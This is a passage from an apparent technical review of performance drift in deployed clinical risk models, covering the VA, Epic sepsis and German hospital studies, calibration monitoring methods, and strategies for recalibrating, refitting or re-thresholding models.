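The cause of a disruption in 2020 is harder to establish. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared alerts from the first version of Epic's sepsis model three weeks before and three weeks after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The number of inpatients fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634, but daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many.

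The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%, partly because operations were cancelled. If everyone who stayed away had been too well to trigger an alert, the remaining patients would still have produced 953 alerts a day, or 14% of the reduced number of patients. The other 410 alerts a day must have come from new or sicker patients, or from a change in how patients' data translated into scores.

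Finlayson and colleagues attribute the problem at Michigan to a changed relation between fever and bacterial sepsis. This explanation is plausible, but the alert counts cannot confirm it because the 24-hospital study did not measure accuracy. Some of the extra alerts may have correctly identified very sick patients. The volume of alerts could still have overwhelmed the nurses, and a workflow designed for bacterial sepsis might not have suited patients with COVID-19.

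### The Veterans Health Administration study

Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, studied the Care Assessment Needs score using a much larger and longer record. The score estimates the risk that a veteran in primary care will be hospitalized or die within 90 days. The version they studied is a logistic regression trained on 2016 data and in use from January 2019. They recalculated each veteran's score for every December from 2016 to 2020, which gave 27.8 million observations of 7.2 million people.

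The study treated the 10% of veterans with the highest scores as flagged. From the 2016 scores to the 2020 scores, PPV fell from 18.3% to 14.3% and the false positive rate rose from 8.5% to 8.8%. Kolla and colleagues multiplied the rise in the false positive rate by the number of veterans without the outcome in the final year, which gave an estimate of 18,288 more false positives. The actual count rose by less than this, from 456,000 to 470,000, because the final year included fewer veterans.

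The published rates are detailed enough to show why PPV fell. When the share of patients flagged is fixed,

PPV = sensitivity × outcome rate ÷ share flagged.

For 2016, PPV is 48.4% × 3.76% ÷ 10%, or 18.2%. The last column below keeps sensitivity at 48.4% and changes only the outcome rate. PPVs in the table differ from the published figures by up to 0.1 percentage points because the underlying rates are rounded.

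| December scores | Mean predicted risk | Outcome rate | Sensitivity | PPV | PPV expected from outcome rate alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 3.7% | 3.76% | 48.4% | 18.2% | 18.2% |
| 2017 | 3.8% | 3.88% | 48.2% | 18.7% | 18.8% |
| 2018 | 3.9% | 3.89% | 47.4% | 18.4% | 18.8% |
| 2019 | 3.9% | 3.13% | 50.2% | 15.7% | 15.2% |
| 2020 | 3.7% | 2.97% | 48.0% | 14.2% | 14.4% |

The lower outcome rate accounts for about 3.8 of the 4.0 points by which PPV fell, and the slight drop in sensitivity for the rest. The lower outcome rate also explains the rise in false positives. If the health system always flags 10% of veterans and fewer veterans have the outcome, more of the flags must be false.

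Kolla and colleagues also looked for causes among the model's inputs. They found marked shifts in 19 of them, including office visits, telehealth use and laboratory tests. Retraining the model without the inputs they had linked to drift did not reduce the decline. This is consistent with the decline coming from hospitalisation becoming less common, which removing inputs would not change.

The study links the decline mainly to COVID-19, but the timing suggests that the pandemic was not the only cause. The largest yearly fall in PPV, from 18.4% to 15.7%, came with the December 2019 scores, whose outcome window ended in March 2020. The outcome rate was 20% lower than a year earlier. Even if no veteran had been hospitalized or died in the last two weeks of that 90-day window, the rate would have fallen by only about 16%. The study analyzed 2016 to 2018 and 2019 to 2020 separately, so neither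 analysis includes this drop, which falls between the two periods.

### Whether the lower PPV was a model failure

The model ranked veterans as well as before. Its AUROC was stable, and the veterans it flagged were still about 4.8 times as likely as the average veteran to have the outcome. A newly trained model with the same sensitivity would have had the same PPV. Even a perfect model could have reached a PPV of only 30% in 2020, because 3% of veterans had the outcome and 10% were flagged.

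The model's predicted risks became less accurate. The average prediction was 3.7% in both 2016 and 2020, but by 2020 that was about 25% higher than the actual event rate. Flagging a fixed percentage of people conceals this error, because the same people would be flagged if every prediction were lowered by the same factor. The error would matter to anyone who used the probabilities to forecast admissions or discuss risk with a patient.

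The flags also became less efficient. Staff who contacted everyone flagged would have reached one veteran with the outcome for every 5.5 contacts in 2016 and one for every 7.0 in 2020. Whether contacting everyone flagged is still worthwhile depends on what a contact costs and how much it helps. If it isn't, the health system could flag fewer people without changing the model.

A quality measure based on the flags also became harder to compare between years. Several Veterans Affairs offices track the share of high-risk veterans who receive palliative care. In the study's version of this measure, the share was 2.9% in 2018 and 2.8% in 2020, but false positives, meaning veterans who survived 90 days without a hospital stay, rose from 61% to 69% of those who received the care. A manager comparing the two years would therefore have been comparing groups with different risks. Veterans counted as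 false positives may still benefit from palliative care.

The fall in PPV therefore counts as drift and may justify a new threshold, but it is not evidence that the model had lost its ability to find high-risk veterans. The miscalibration, however, was a failure of the model.

### Calibration and late data in four deployed systems

*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four systems at one healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months without changes to the models or thresholds. Calibration worsened here too, this time along with AUROC. System A, which predicts whether an inpatient will move to intensive care within 24 hours, made 1.24 million predictions for about 105,000 patients. The table gives its results with 95% intervals.

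| Period | AUROC | Calibration slope | Calibration intercept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | 0.82 (0.81 to 0.83) | 1.01 (0.97 to 1.05) | 0.02 (−0.01 to 0.05) |
| First 6 months of use | 0.81 (0.79 to 0.82) | 0.88 (0.82 to 0.94) | −0.18 (−0.24 to −0.12) |
| After 6 months | 0.78 (0.76 to 0.80) | 0.71 (0.65 to 0.77) | −0.36 (−0.42 to −0.30) |

In the first six months, the fall in AUROC could have been chance, but the calibration slope and intercept had clearly changed. By the later period, the slope was 0.71, which means the predictions had become too extreme. A hospital that checked only AUROC would have noticed the problem months later than one that also checked calibration.

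System B, a sepsis model, followed the same pattern. The evidence is weaker for System D, which predicts adverse outcomes from scans. Its AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.83 in the first six months, the largest early drop of the four systems, while its calibration slope fell from 1.03 to 0.95. Both changes could be due to chance, so the data don't show that calibration worsened first. Hospitals should therefore track both measures.

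Kopanitsa then compared possible causes by testing which indicators varied with the calibration slope. For System A, when the share of missing inputs was one standard deviation higher, the slope was 0.42 standard deviations lower. The figure was 0.35 for late data, 0.18 for changes in the outcome rate and 0.05 for changes in patient demographics, though the demographics figure could easily be zero. Most of the additional missing data were recent vital signs, pending laboratory results and unfinished documentation.

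These associations do not prove that missing data caused the miscalibration. Two measures that both drift steadily over 24 months will correlate even if neither affects the other. The pooled analysis of all four systems reduces this problem by adjusting for time, but a software update could still have separately increased missing data and harmed calibration. The link with demographics may be weak only because the patients changed little.

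The results are also hard to apply elsewhere because all four systems came from one organisation. Kopanitsa anonymised the systems, so outsiders cannot check whether a local event, such as a new laboratory system, contributed to the drift. Ward teams also acted on System A's scores. If they prevented some transfers to intensive care, the model would appear to overpredict risk, and this feedback effect can resemble drift.

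### Detecting drift once outcomes are known

The simplest method is a rolling window. Each day or week, the hospital recalculates PPV, sensitivity and calibration on the most recent patients whose outcomes it knows. A longer window reacts more slowly to a change. Suppose PPV on the ward from earlier sections drops overnight from 30% to 20%. Thirty days later, PPV over a 90-day window is still 27%, while PPV over a 30-day window has fallen to 20%. But the 30-day figure varies more by chance, with a standard error of 2.3 percentage points compared with 1.3 for the 90-day figure.

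Control limits help staff decide which movements to investigate:

1. Calculate the average PPV, *p*, over a stable baseline period.
2. For each new month with *n* flags, calculate the standard deviation expected by chance, √[*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*].
3. Draw limits three standard deviations above and below *p*.
4. Investigate any month outside them.

With 405 flags a month and a baseline of 30%, the control limits are 23% and 37%. *Applying normalized p-control charts for early detection of local COVID-19 outbreaks* explains that if nothing has changed, each point has a 0.27% chance of falling outside the limits, or one false alarm in about 370 points. That is one false alarm in about 31 years on a monthly chart, or one about every 15 days on an hourly chart. *State of the AI* describes a radiology team that uses such charts in routine monitoring, with weekly checks of use, failures and changes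 in the data.

Both methods require someone to choose a window length before knowing how quickly the model will change. Sharon Davis, Michael Matheny and colleagues designed a test of calibration that adjusts the window itself. Vanderbilt University Medical Center (2020), where they work, describes it as an alternative to updating models on a fixed schedule. It works as follows:

1. When a patient's outcome arrives, compare the predicted risk with the risk given by a running calibration curve, and record the size of the gap.
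2. Adjust the curve slightly toward the new outcome.
3. Add the gap to a window of recent gaps.
4. Split the window into older and newer parts at many different points, and test whether the newer gaps are larger than chance would explain.
5. If they are, raise an alarm and discard the older part.

Suppose the window holds 1,000 patients, and the average gap is 2 percentage points for the first 700 and 5 points for the last 300. If the difference is too large to attribute to chance, the test raises an alarm and keeps only the last 300 patients. While calibration is stable, the window grows and the test becomes more sensitive to small changes. The patients kept after an alarm could also be used to update the model. In the researchers' simulations, most of them dated from after the drift began.

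Repeated testing increases the risk of a false alarm. *A grouped calibration test for logistic regression* (2026) presents a test that sorts patients into fixed risk groups and keeps running totals of observed and expected events in each. In simulations, the test detected a calibration slope of 0.8 in 99% of runs after 2,000 patients. But checking the accumulating results ten times, with a 5% false-alarm rate at each check, raised the overall false-alarm rate to 21%. Using 0.5% at each check lowered the overall rate to 3%.

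Totals that accumulate from launch also respond slowly to recent drift, because two good years can outweigh one bad month. The study therefore recommends restarting the totals each month or quarter. Separate periods share no patients, so ten tests at the 5% level would have a 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, chance of at least one false alarm. This makes correcting for repeated looks even more important.

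*When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) presents PITMonitor, a calibration monitor that lets teams keep checking a model with no fixed end date while controlling false alarms. It has little power to detect drift just after launch, and staff must inspect a histogram after an alarm to see the direction of the drift. Changes in the data stream can also raise its long-run false-alarm rate, which is a concern for hospitals with strong seasonal patterns.

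### Detecting drift before outcomes are known

Outcomes for System A arrived within one to three days, but diagnoses for System C, which supports specialist clinics, took two to eight weeks. Kopanitsa recommends monitoring missing inputs, delays and the distribution of scores in the meantime, then using outcomes to confirm any problem. The number of scores and the share of patients flagged are also available immediately. These checks take little effort and would have revealed the empty heart rate field in Boston on the first day.

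Formal tests compare recent data with a reference sample. One common measure is the population stability index (PSI). The team divides an input, such as age, into ten ranges that each contain 10% of the reference patients. If *pᵢ* is the reference share in a range and *qᵢ* the recent share,

PSI = Σ (*qᵢ* − *pᵢ*) × ln(*qᵢ* ÷ *pᵢ*).

By convention, a PSI above 0.2 triggers an alarm, but with few patients, chance alone can produce that value. With ten ranges and a large reference sample, the average PSI without drift is roughly 9 ÷ *n*, where *n* is the number of patients in the batch. This average is 0.18 for 50 patients and 0.045 for 200.

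Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, tested how often the population stability index (PSI) raises false alarms. Singh drew 30 daily batches from the same reference data, a census income dataset with 14 variables, so there was no drift to detect. PSI raised alarms on all 30 days with batches of 50, on 29 days with batches of 100, and on an average of 1.6 days with batches of 200. A small ward that checks PSI daily could therefore get a false alarm almost every time.

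The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, did much better in Singh's experiment, with false alarms on at most 0.4 days in 30. A hospital that tests every input separately shouldn't expect a rate that low, because even one daily test at the 5% level should give false alarms on about 1.5 days in 30. With 14 independent inputs, there would be at least one false alarm on about half of all days. Singh reports that a stricter threshold for multiple tests reduced false alarms, but the detailed results show the same counts with and without it.

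Testing the model's scores instead of its inputs avoids many of these comparisons. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, did this for a model that predicts death within two weeks, using records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals:

1. Run the model on a reference sample and save the scores.
2. Run it on patients from the latest 14 days.
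3. Measure how much more similar scores are within each group than between the groups.
4. Raise an alarm if chance would rarely produce so large a difference.
5. Move the window forward one day and repeat.

The test detected no shift when two hospitals adopted a more sensitive assay for troponin, a marker of heart damage. Finlayson and colleagues list this change as a possible cause of model failure. The test did detect shifts when one hospital changed how often it ordered two other blood tests, BNP and D-dimer. AUROC for patients with respiratory disease fell by 0.12 after these shifts. For COVID-19, the test found no shift over the pandemic period as a whole, but the 14-day windows showed one in April 2020, during the first wave.

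The troponin result doesn't prove that the new assay was harmless, because a test on scores can miss a change in the risk that a score corresponds to. In the fever example, the virus and the harmless change in inputs produced identical scores. The test can also err the other way, raising an alarm when the patients have changed but the model still predicts their risks correctly.

### When there are too few events

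Suppose 20 patients deteriorate each month at a small hospital, and its model catches 80% of them, or 16 on average. The model then gets worse and catches 70%, or 14 on average. Those two extra missed patients a month matter, but a stable model would catch 14 or fewer in about one month in five by chance.

The table shows how long an alarm would take on average in this hospital and in one with 150 deteriorations a month. Both hospitals check sensitivity monthly and raise an alarm when it falls below a limit two or three standard deviations under 80%.

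| Events a month | Limit | Alarm if the model catches | Average time between false alarms | Average time to detect a fall to 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3 standard deviations | 10 or fewer | About 32 years | 21 months |
| 20 | 2 standard deviations | 12 or fewer | 31 months | 4 months |
| 150 | 3 standard deviations | 105 or fewer | More than 30 years | 2 months |
| 150 | 2 standard deviations | 110 or fewer | 34 months | 1 month |

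The usual limit of three standard deviations is a poor choice for the small hospital. Lowering the limit to allow a false alarm every two and a half years shortens the average wait for detection from 21 months to about four. Label lag adds to these waits, so detection would take three months longer for a model with a 90-day outcome. Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022), in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, suggest that small organisations explore monitoring models together through regional networks that share health data. Pooling data would provide more events, but the combined figures could hide a problem at one hospital.

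The same can happen to a group of patients within one hospital. Suppose 15 of the larger hospital's 150 monthly events occur in patients who need an interpreter, and sensitivity for this group falls from 80% to 50%. Overall sensitivity falls only to 77%, a drop of less than one standard deviation. A separate chart for the group, with a limit of three standard deviations, would detect the fall in two months on average. A fall to only 70% would take about 20 months to detect.

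Separate charts also produce more false alarms. A chart for a group with 15 events a month would give a false alarm about every 20 years, so ten such charts would give one about every two years. That rate seems acceptable, but according to *Emerging algorithmic bias*, current practice is to monitor and update models for the patient population as a whole.

The total size of a group can be misleading, because only patients with the outcome contribute to sensitivity. A group of 1,000 patients with 10 events provides less information about missed cases than a group of 200 with 30. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) make this point in *KAISEN*, a study of synthetic patients. They also tested CUSUM, which adds up small shortfalls over time and raises an alarm when the total passes a limit. It suits slow declines, which may never push a single month outside a control limit. But false alarms and missed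 changes depended more on the sample of simulated patients than on the disease, and a limit tuned on one set of patients did not transfer to another. A hospital should therefore set its limits using its own records from a stable period and check them on records from a different period.

### Tracing a change to its cause

Davis and colleagues report that a model predicting suicidal thoughts and suicide attempts at Vanderbilt appeared to perform much worse in February 2021 because the hospital had begun applying it to a much broader group of patients. The number of patients staff would need to screen to find one true case (1 ÷ PPV) rose from a typical 19 to 136. Among the original patients, the number was 22, so the model's performance for them had hardly changed. Staff still had to decide whether screening 136 people for each case was worthwhile in the new clinics.

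The quickest checks should come first when a hospital looks for the cause of an alarm:

1. Check the data feed for missing fields, new codes, delays and a change in the number of scores.
2. Recalculate performance for the wards and patient groups the model served before the change.
3. Calculate the PPV expected from the new outcome rate, keeping sensitivity and the false positive rate at their old values.
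4. If a gap remains, compare predicted and observed risks among patients with similar data, such as those with a fever, to find where the relation has changed.
5. Ask clinicians what changed around that date, including tests, treatments, coding rules and admission policies.

For the veterans' model, the third check explains most of the fall in PPV. Because that health system flags a fixed share of patients, the calculation should hold sensitivity and the share flagged constant and let the false positive rate change. For the fever model after the virus arrives, the outcome rate is still 48 in 1,000, so the expected PPV remains 20%. The actual PPV is 10%, and the fourth check would show that the shortfall comes from patients with a fever.

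These checks sometimes leave more than one explanation. Davis and colleagues also followed LACE+, a readmission model, at Vanderbilt from January 2018 to March 2022. In the last year, the ratio of observed to predicted readmissions may have begun to fall. Better care could have prevented readmissions, or the model could have started to overestimate risk for some other reason. More patients might also have been readmitted to other hospitals, which Vanderbilt's records would not show. Data from those hospitals could test the last explanation, but distinguishing better care from a failing model requires evidence about how many patients would have been readmitted without that care.

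## Deciding when to recalibrate, retrain, pause or retire a model

Once a hospital knows why a model's performance has changed, it should make the smallest change that removes the cause. Larger changes need more data and testing, and they alter more of what staff have learned to expect from the model. The options below are ordered from the smallest change to the largest.

| Response | Fault it cures | What stays the same |
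|---|---|---|
| Repair the data feed | Inputs are missing, late or miscoded | The model and the threshold |
| Move the threshold | Staff get too many or too few flags | Every patient's score |
| Adjust the intercept | Predicted risks are all too high or all too low | The order of patients |
| Adjust the intercept and slope | Predicted risks are also too extreme or too bunched | The order of patients |
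| Refit | Some inputs now matter more or less than before | The list of inputs |
| Replace | The inputs no longer carry enough information, or better ones exist | The decision and the workflow |
| Switch off | The flags do more harm than good and no update fixes them | Usual care |

*Learning from drops*, a paper on using AI with blood tests for cancer, similarly recommends recalibrating a model when it still ranks patients well, and re-estimating its weights only when the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed substantially.

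Teams should repair the data feed before recalibrating a model. In the intensive care model that Kopanitsa followed, missing inputs increased as the calibration slope fell. If the missing data caused the fall, recalibrating would fit the model to faulty data, and its predictions would be wrong again as soon as someone repaired the feed.

### An intercept correction with numbers

The fever model from the previous section predicts a 20% risk of sepsis for patients with a fever and 1% for everyone else. When sepsis became half as common, the model predicted 45 cases in 1,000 patients, but only 24 occurred. An intercept correction adds one constant, *a*, to every patient's log-odds:

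logit(new risk) = logit(old risk) + *a*.

The analyst finds *a* by fitting a logistic regression that holds the old log-odds fixed and estimates only *a*. *Validation and Recalibration of Two Multivariable Prognostic Models for Survival and Independence* describes this method for stroke patients. Here *a* is −0.72, which multiplies everyone's predicted odds by 0.49.

| Patients | Old prediction | New prediction | Cases now predicted | Actual cases |
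|---|---|---|---|---|
| 184 with a fever | 20% | 10.9% | 20 | 20 |
| 816 without | 1% | 0.5% | 4 | 4 |

The effect on staff depends on how the hospital sets its threshold. If it flags a fixed share of patients, it still flags the same patients. If it flags everyone with a risk above 15%, it now flags nobody. Flagging nobody is right if a visit is worthwhile only above 15%, but it may surprise the ward.

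The same correction works badly for the virus that gave 200 patients without sepsis a fever. An *a* of −0.68 brings the predicted total down from 86 to the correct 48, but the model then predicts 45 cases among patients with a fever, where 40 occur, and three among the others, where eight occur. Adjusting the slope as well would fix this toy model because it has only one input. In a model with many inputs, a slope adjustment changes all the weights by the same factor, so reducing the weight on fever without changing the weight on blood pressure would require a refit.

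### What refitting adds

*External validation of five predictive models for postoperative cardiopulmonary morbidity* applied all three statistical updates to a model that predicts heart and lung complications after lung surgery. The original model was poorly calibrated for the Chinese patients in the study.

| | Original | Intercept | Intercept and slope | Refitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | −2.465 | −3.119 | −3.412 | −1.914 |
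| Weight on age | 0.026 | 0.026 | 0.035 | 0.017 |
| Weight on open-chest surgery | 0.497 | 0.497 | 0.666 | −0.917 |
| Weight on chronic kidney disease | 0.152 | 0.152 | 0.204 | 1.543 |
| AUROC | 0.694 | 0.695 | 0.695 | 0.703 |

All three updates achieved adequate calibration. Refitting added 0.008 to the AUROC, which is small compared with the width of the original model's 95% interval (0.636 to 0.753). It also reversed the effect of open-chest surgery, which raises predicted risk in the original model but lowers it in the refitted one. The reversal may be due to local surgeons choosing patients for the operation differently, but it could also be chance. A hospital would need a good reason to prefer the refitted model to the simple intercept correction.

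### Choosing the simplest adequate update

Davis, Greevy and colleagues (2019), in *A nonparametric updating method to correct clinical prediction model drift*, turned this preference for small changes into a statistical test. It works for regression and machine-learning models alike, and it allows for the uncertainty that comes from a limited number of recent patients. A hospital can apply the same principle as follows:

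1. Draw a random sample, with replacement, from recent patients whose outcomes are known.
2. Use the sample to make each candidate update, from an intercept correction to a full refit, and keep the original model as another candidate.
3. Measure the accuracy of every candidate on the recent patients left out of the sample.
4. Repeat many times, then choose the simplest candidate whose accuracy is not clearly worse than the best.

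In simulations, the recommendations of Davis and colleagues generally matched the fault:

| Simulated change | Usual recommendation |
|---|---|
| None | No update |
| Different mix of patients | No update or modest recalibration |
| Different outcome rate | Intercept correction |
| Different relation between inputs and outcome | Refit |

The updates the test recommended gave calibration as good as or better than more complex updates. The test did less well on two models built from Veterans Affairs hospital admissions. With few recent patients, it sometimes chose a simpler update than later results supported, because a small sample makes it hard to show that any candidate is clearly better.

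In a very large health system, even a trivial improvement from updating a model can be statistically significant. In their 2022 review, Davis and colleagues warned that the tests used to choose an update look for statistical differences instead of clinically important ones. The tests also don't check whether the best available update restores enough performance, so a hospital needs a separate minimum standard for performance.

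The approach has also worked over a longer period. *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models* describes how Davis's group monitored a model that predicts kidney injury after cardiac catheterisation for six years. Monitoring led them to retrain the model once and recalibrate it twice. These updates improved calibration, while the original model overpredicted risk.

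Older comparisons disagree about whether to update on a schedule. In 2021, *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* found that every updating strategy beat leaving the model alone. Recalibration did best when updates were frequent, and refitting never beat it. In 2023, *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* found that updating moved calibration further from its target when the event rate was constant. When the rate rose or fell, the model without updates drifted further off target each period.

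These results are compatible because each update corrects some drift but adds sampling error. On a ward where 5% of patients deteriorate, an intercept estimated from 20 events has a standard error of about 0.25. An error that large would turn a correct prediction of 10% into 8% or 12.5%. With 450 events, the standard error falls to about 0.05. Frequent updates therefore suit large hospitals with changing event rates, while a small hospital with a stable rate may do better to wait.

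Choosing how much past data to use involves a similar compromise. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival*, a 2022 study of COVID-19 inpatients, used the latest 2,000 patients. A shorter window would have followed the pandemic more closely but given less reliable estimates.

### More alerts from a delirium model with stable ranking

Some faults can be fixed by changing only the model's threshold. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2024) tested models for delirium, sepsis and acute kidney injury at two German hospitals. The researchers trained the models on data from earlier years, froze them and ran them on records up to 2021. AUROC did not differ significantly between years for any model at either hospital, but the number of alerts rose at the community hospital in Nürtingen.

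| Model and year | Patients with the condition | Patients with an alert | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delirium, 2018 | 2.2% | 10.8% | 0.976 |
| Delirium, 2021 | 2.6% | 15.4% | 0.962 |
| Sepsis, 2018 | 1.7% | 11.9% | 0.963 |
| Sepsis, 2021 | 1.7% | 17.2% | 0.956 |

The AUROCs are high partly because the researchers scored each patient at the end of the stay, when the record was complete. Alerts rose by 43% for delirium and 45% for sepsis. Even if every septic patient had an alert, PPV for sepsis could have been at most 14% in 2018 and 10% in 2021. The rise in alerts began before the pandemic, and the researchers think it happened because records contained more observations each year. At the other hospital, a heart and diabetes centre, alert rates stayed stable.

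The study concludes that these shifts did not affect clinical utility, because net benefit did not differ significantly between years. But the sepsis threshold was a risk of 2.67%, and at that threshold net benefit counts 36 needless alerts as equal to one missed case. The extra 53 alerts per 1,000 patients would therefore reduce net benefit by at most 1.5 true positives per 1,000. That trade-off is reasonable if staff have time for every alert. If they don't, the hospital should raise the threshold, which requires no change to the model.

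Recalibration would be riskier here. Calibration had shifted for delirium and sepsis, whose labels came from discharge codes, but not for kidney injury, whose labels came from standard clinical criteria. The researchers therefore suspect that the labels caused the shift. If coders had changed their habits, recalibrating would fit the model to the new coding even though patients' true risk had stayed the same.

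### Retraining after an alarm in Toronto

Subasri and colleagues, who detected shifts at seven Toronto hospitals from the model's scores alone, also tested two remedies. Transfer learning, which continues training a model from one group of hospitals on records from another, helped to a degree that depended on the type of hospital. Continual learning updated the model on recent patients whenever the test raised an alarm. During the pandemic, the updated model ranked patients better than a model without updates.

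Retraining requires outcome data, even though the alarm does not. The outcome in the study was death within two weeks, so recent data became usable quickly. With a 90-day outcome, a hospital that retrained immediately after an alarm would be using data almost entirely from patients seen before the shift. Changing the threshold or pausing the model would be a better immediate response.

The best trigger for continual updates is also uncertain. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) concludes that current evidence in medical imaging does not favour any particular trigger or updating schedule.

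### How a better average can hide a worse update

An updated model can have a higher AUROC and still misrank pairs of patients that the old model ranked correctly. Suppose the old model ranks 800 of 1,000 pairs correctly and the new one 820, so AUROC rises from 0.80 to 0.82. The new model may have corrected 100 of the old model's 200 errors while making 80 new ones. Clinicians who had learned when to trust the old model would not expect those 80 errors.

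In 2023, Ötles and colleagues proposed a measure of this called rank-based compatibility, which is the share of pairs the old model ranked correctly that the new one also ranks correctly. In this example, it is 720 ÷ 800 = 90%. Compatibility alone is not enough, because a copy of the old model would score 100% without correcting any errors.

*MedCL-Bench* (Zeng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that training biomedical language models on one new task after another made them worse at earlier tasks. A hospital that tested a model only on the newest task would miss this decline.

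### Adding laboratory results to an emergency department model

*Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?* (Siddappa, Raju and colleagues, November 2026) simulated an update that gives a model a new source of data, using 78,475 visits to one US emergency department. The models scored patients three hours after arrival, when 83% had laboratory results.

The old model used triage information and vital signs. The researchers compared two replacements, one retrained on the same inputs and one that also used laboratory results and whether the patient had any such results. The comparison is useful because retraining reorders some patients even when the inputs stay the same. For predicting hospital admission, adding the laboratory data raised AUROC from 0.767 to 0.802. If staff reviewed the 20% of patients scored highest by the model with laboratory data, they would see 38.4% of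 all patients later admitted, compared with 35.9% for the model retrained without it.

But the model with laboratory results flagged fewer of the admitted patients who had no results. An average test set had about 889 such patients. The retrained model flagged 167 of them (18.8%), and the model with laboratory results flagged 38 (4.2%). For each patient without results that it no longer flagged, the model with laboratory results flagged about three more admitted patients with results than the retrained model did.

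The larger of two separate effects came from whether a patient had been tested at all. Clinicians order fewer tests for patients who seem well, so the updated model gave untested patients lower scores. Their average prediction fell from 33.9% to 26.7%, closer to the 22.7% who were admitted, but the lower scores also meant fewer alerts for untested patients who were sick.

The other effect changed the order among untested patients. In the linear models, laboratory results accounted for some of the risk previously attributed to age, and the weight on age fell from 0.55 to 0.41. Untested patients had no results to make up for the lower weight. The update reversed 5.7% of the pairs of untested patients that the original model had ranked correctly, compared with 4.0% for ordinary retraining, and ranked the group slightly worse overall. Models built from decision trees showed little of this reordering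 but lost almost as many alerts.

Adding the text of chest X-ray reports instead did not improve AUROC and produced almost no extra reordering. When the researchers used laboratory results to predict intensive care admission or death, a list of the top 5% included 22.7% of untested patients with that outcome, down from 30.7%. That estimate is less certain because each test set had only about 24 such patients.

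Siddappa and colleagues then tried to protect untested patients in several ways.

| Version | AUROC | Admitted patients without laboratory results who were flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained on the old inputs | 0.767 | 18.8% |
| Updated with laboratory results | 0.802 | 4.2% |
| Old model frozen, laboratory results added on top | 0.797 | 7.3% |
| Update trained for rank-based compatibility | 0.790 | 11.3% |
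| Old model's score kept for untested patients | 0.798 | 13.9% |
| Update with separate thresholds | 0.802 | 18.7% |

Freezing the old model kept untested patients in the same order, but tested patients still moved ahead of them. Compatibility training also failed to protect untested patients' places. The fix that worked gave untested patients the same share of the list as after ordinary retraining, without changing the model. The list then included 38.1% of all admitted patients, compared with 38.4% without the fix.

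The results held at a second hospital, where the researchers had recorded their predictions before training any model. The share of untested admitted patients on the list fell from 22.6% to 4.9%, and separate thresholds restored it to 22.4%. The thresholds did not work equally well for all patients. At the first hospital, they flagged 11.7% of untested Black patients who were later admitted, while ordinary retraining flagged 14.2%.

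The researchers acknowledge several limits. They simulated the updates on past records, so the study shows missed alerts but not harm to patients. Both hospitals were US academic centres, and the study did not test deep neural networks. Admission is partly a clinician's decision, and a doctor who already plans to admit a patient may order tests for that reason. The updated model may therefore have learned to predict doctors' intentions, much as Epic's first sepsis model seemed to do.

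That makes the higher overall figure less impressive, because many of the extra patients on the list may already have had a doctor's attention, while an alert for an untested patient could be the first sign of trouble. No one yet knows whether early alerts help untested patients more, but hospitals can easily report catch rates for patients with and without the new data before they approve the update.

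### Whether pre-trained record models last longer

A model that lost less accuracy over time would need fewer updates. Some developers therefore start from a model pre-trained on large numbers of patient records, then train a small classifier on its summary of each patient. In 2023, *EHR foundation models improve robustness in the presence of temporal distribution shift* compared such models with logistic regression on counts of events in the record. On tasks where performance declined, AUROC after five to nine years had fallen by an average of 3% for the pre-trained transformer models and 7% for logistic regression.

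Newer work makes the advantage of pre-training look less general. In *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay*, the Hong Kong study described earlier, an ordinary tree-based model trained on 2008 data had an AUROC only 3% below that of one trained on 2017 data. The tasks differ, so the results aren't directly comparable, but the study shows that some predictions stay accurate for years without pre-training.

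A smaller decline in performance is also less useful if the model starts from a lower score. *Count-Based Approaches Remain Strong* (2025) compared the two approaches at a single point in time. The best count-based model scored 0.917 for predicting pancreatic cancer and 0.816 for long hospital stays, compared with 0.859 and 0.795 for the best model built on a pre-trained one. If the 2023 rates of decline applied, the count-based model would still lead for cancer several years later, at 0.853 to 0.833, but fall behind for long stays, at 0.759 to 0.771. This calculation is only an illustration because it combines two unrelated studies, but it shows why a hospital should compare the performance it expects from each model in later years.

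Pre-training doesn't remove the need for local work either. *Foundation models for electronic health records* (2025) found that classifiers built on pre-trained models can perform much worse on a new dataset, and that further training on that dataset can reduce the loss. *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models* reports that pre-trained models matched tree-based ones with fewer than 100 labelled patients but needed local recalibration. Needing so few labels could be their main advantage after a sudden shift, when a hospital has few recent outcomes. None of these three newer studies measures decline over several years, so they don't confirm or overturn the 2023 result.

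### Writing the rules before launch

A hospital should extend the limits it sets before a silent run to live use, with rules for when to investigate, update or stop the model. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a 2026 review of reviews, found that standards for action thresholds and accountability remain incomplete. One review it covers found that 84% of implementation frameworks addressed planning, but only 24% addressed improvement after launch.

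*From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models* proposes numerical standards for acceptance: a calibration slope between 0.90 and 1.10, an average calibration error below 0.03, and net benefit above the baseline. The limit on calibration error is too lenient for rare outcomes. At the Nürtingen hospital, where 1.7% of patients had sepsis, a model that predicted zero risk for everyone would have an error of 0.017 and still meet that limit.

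The limits on the calibration slope are too strict for small samples. For a perfectly calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.85 and a 5% event rate, chance alone would push the slope outside those limits in about one month in seven with 150 events a month, and in more than half of months with 20 events. With 450 events over three months, this would happen about 1% of the time.

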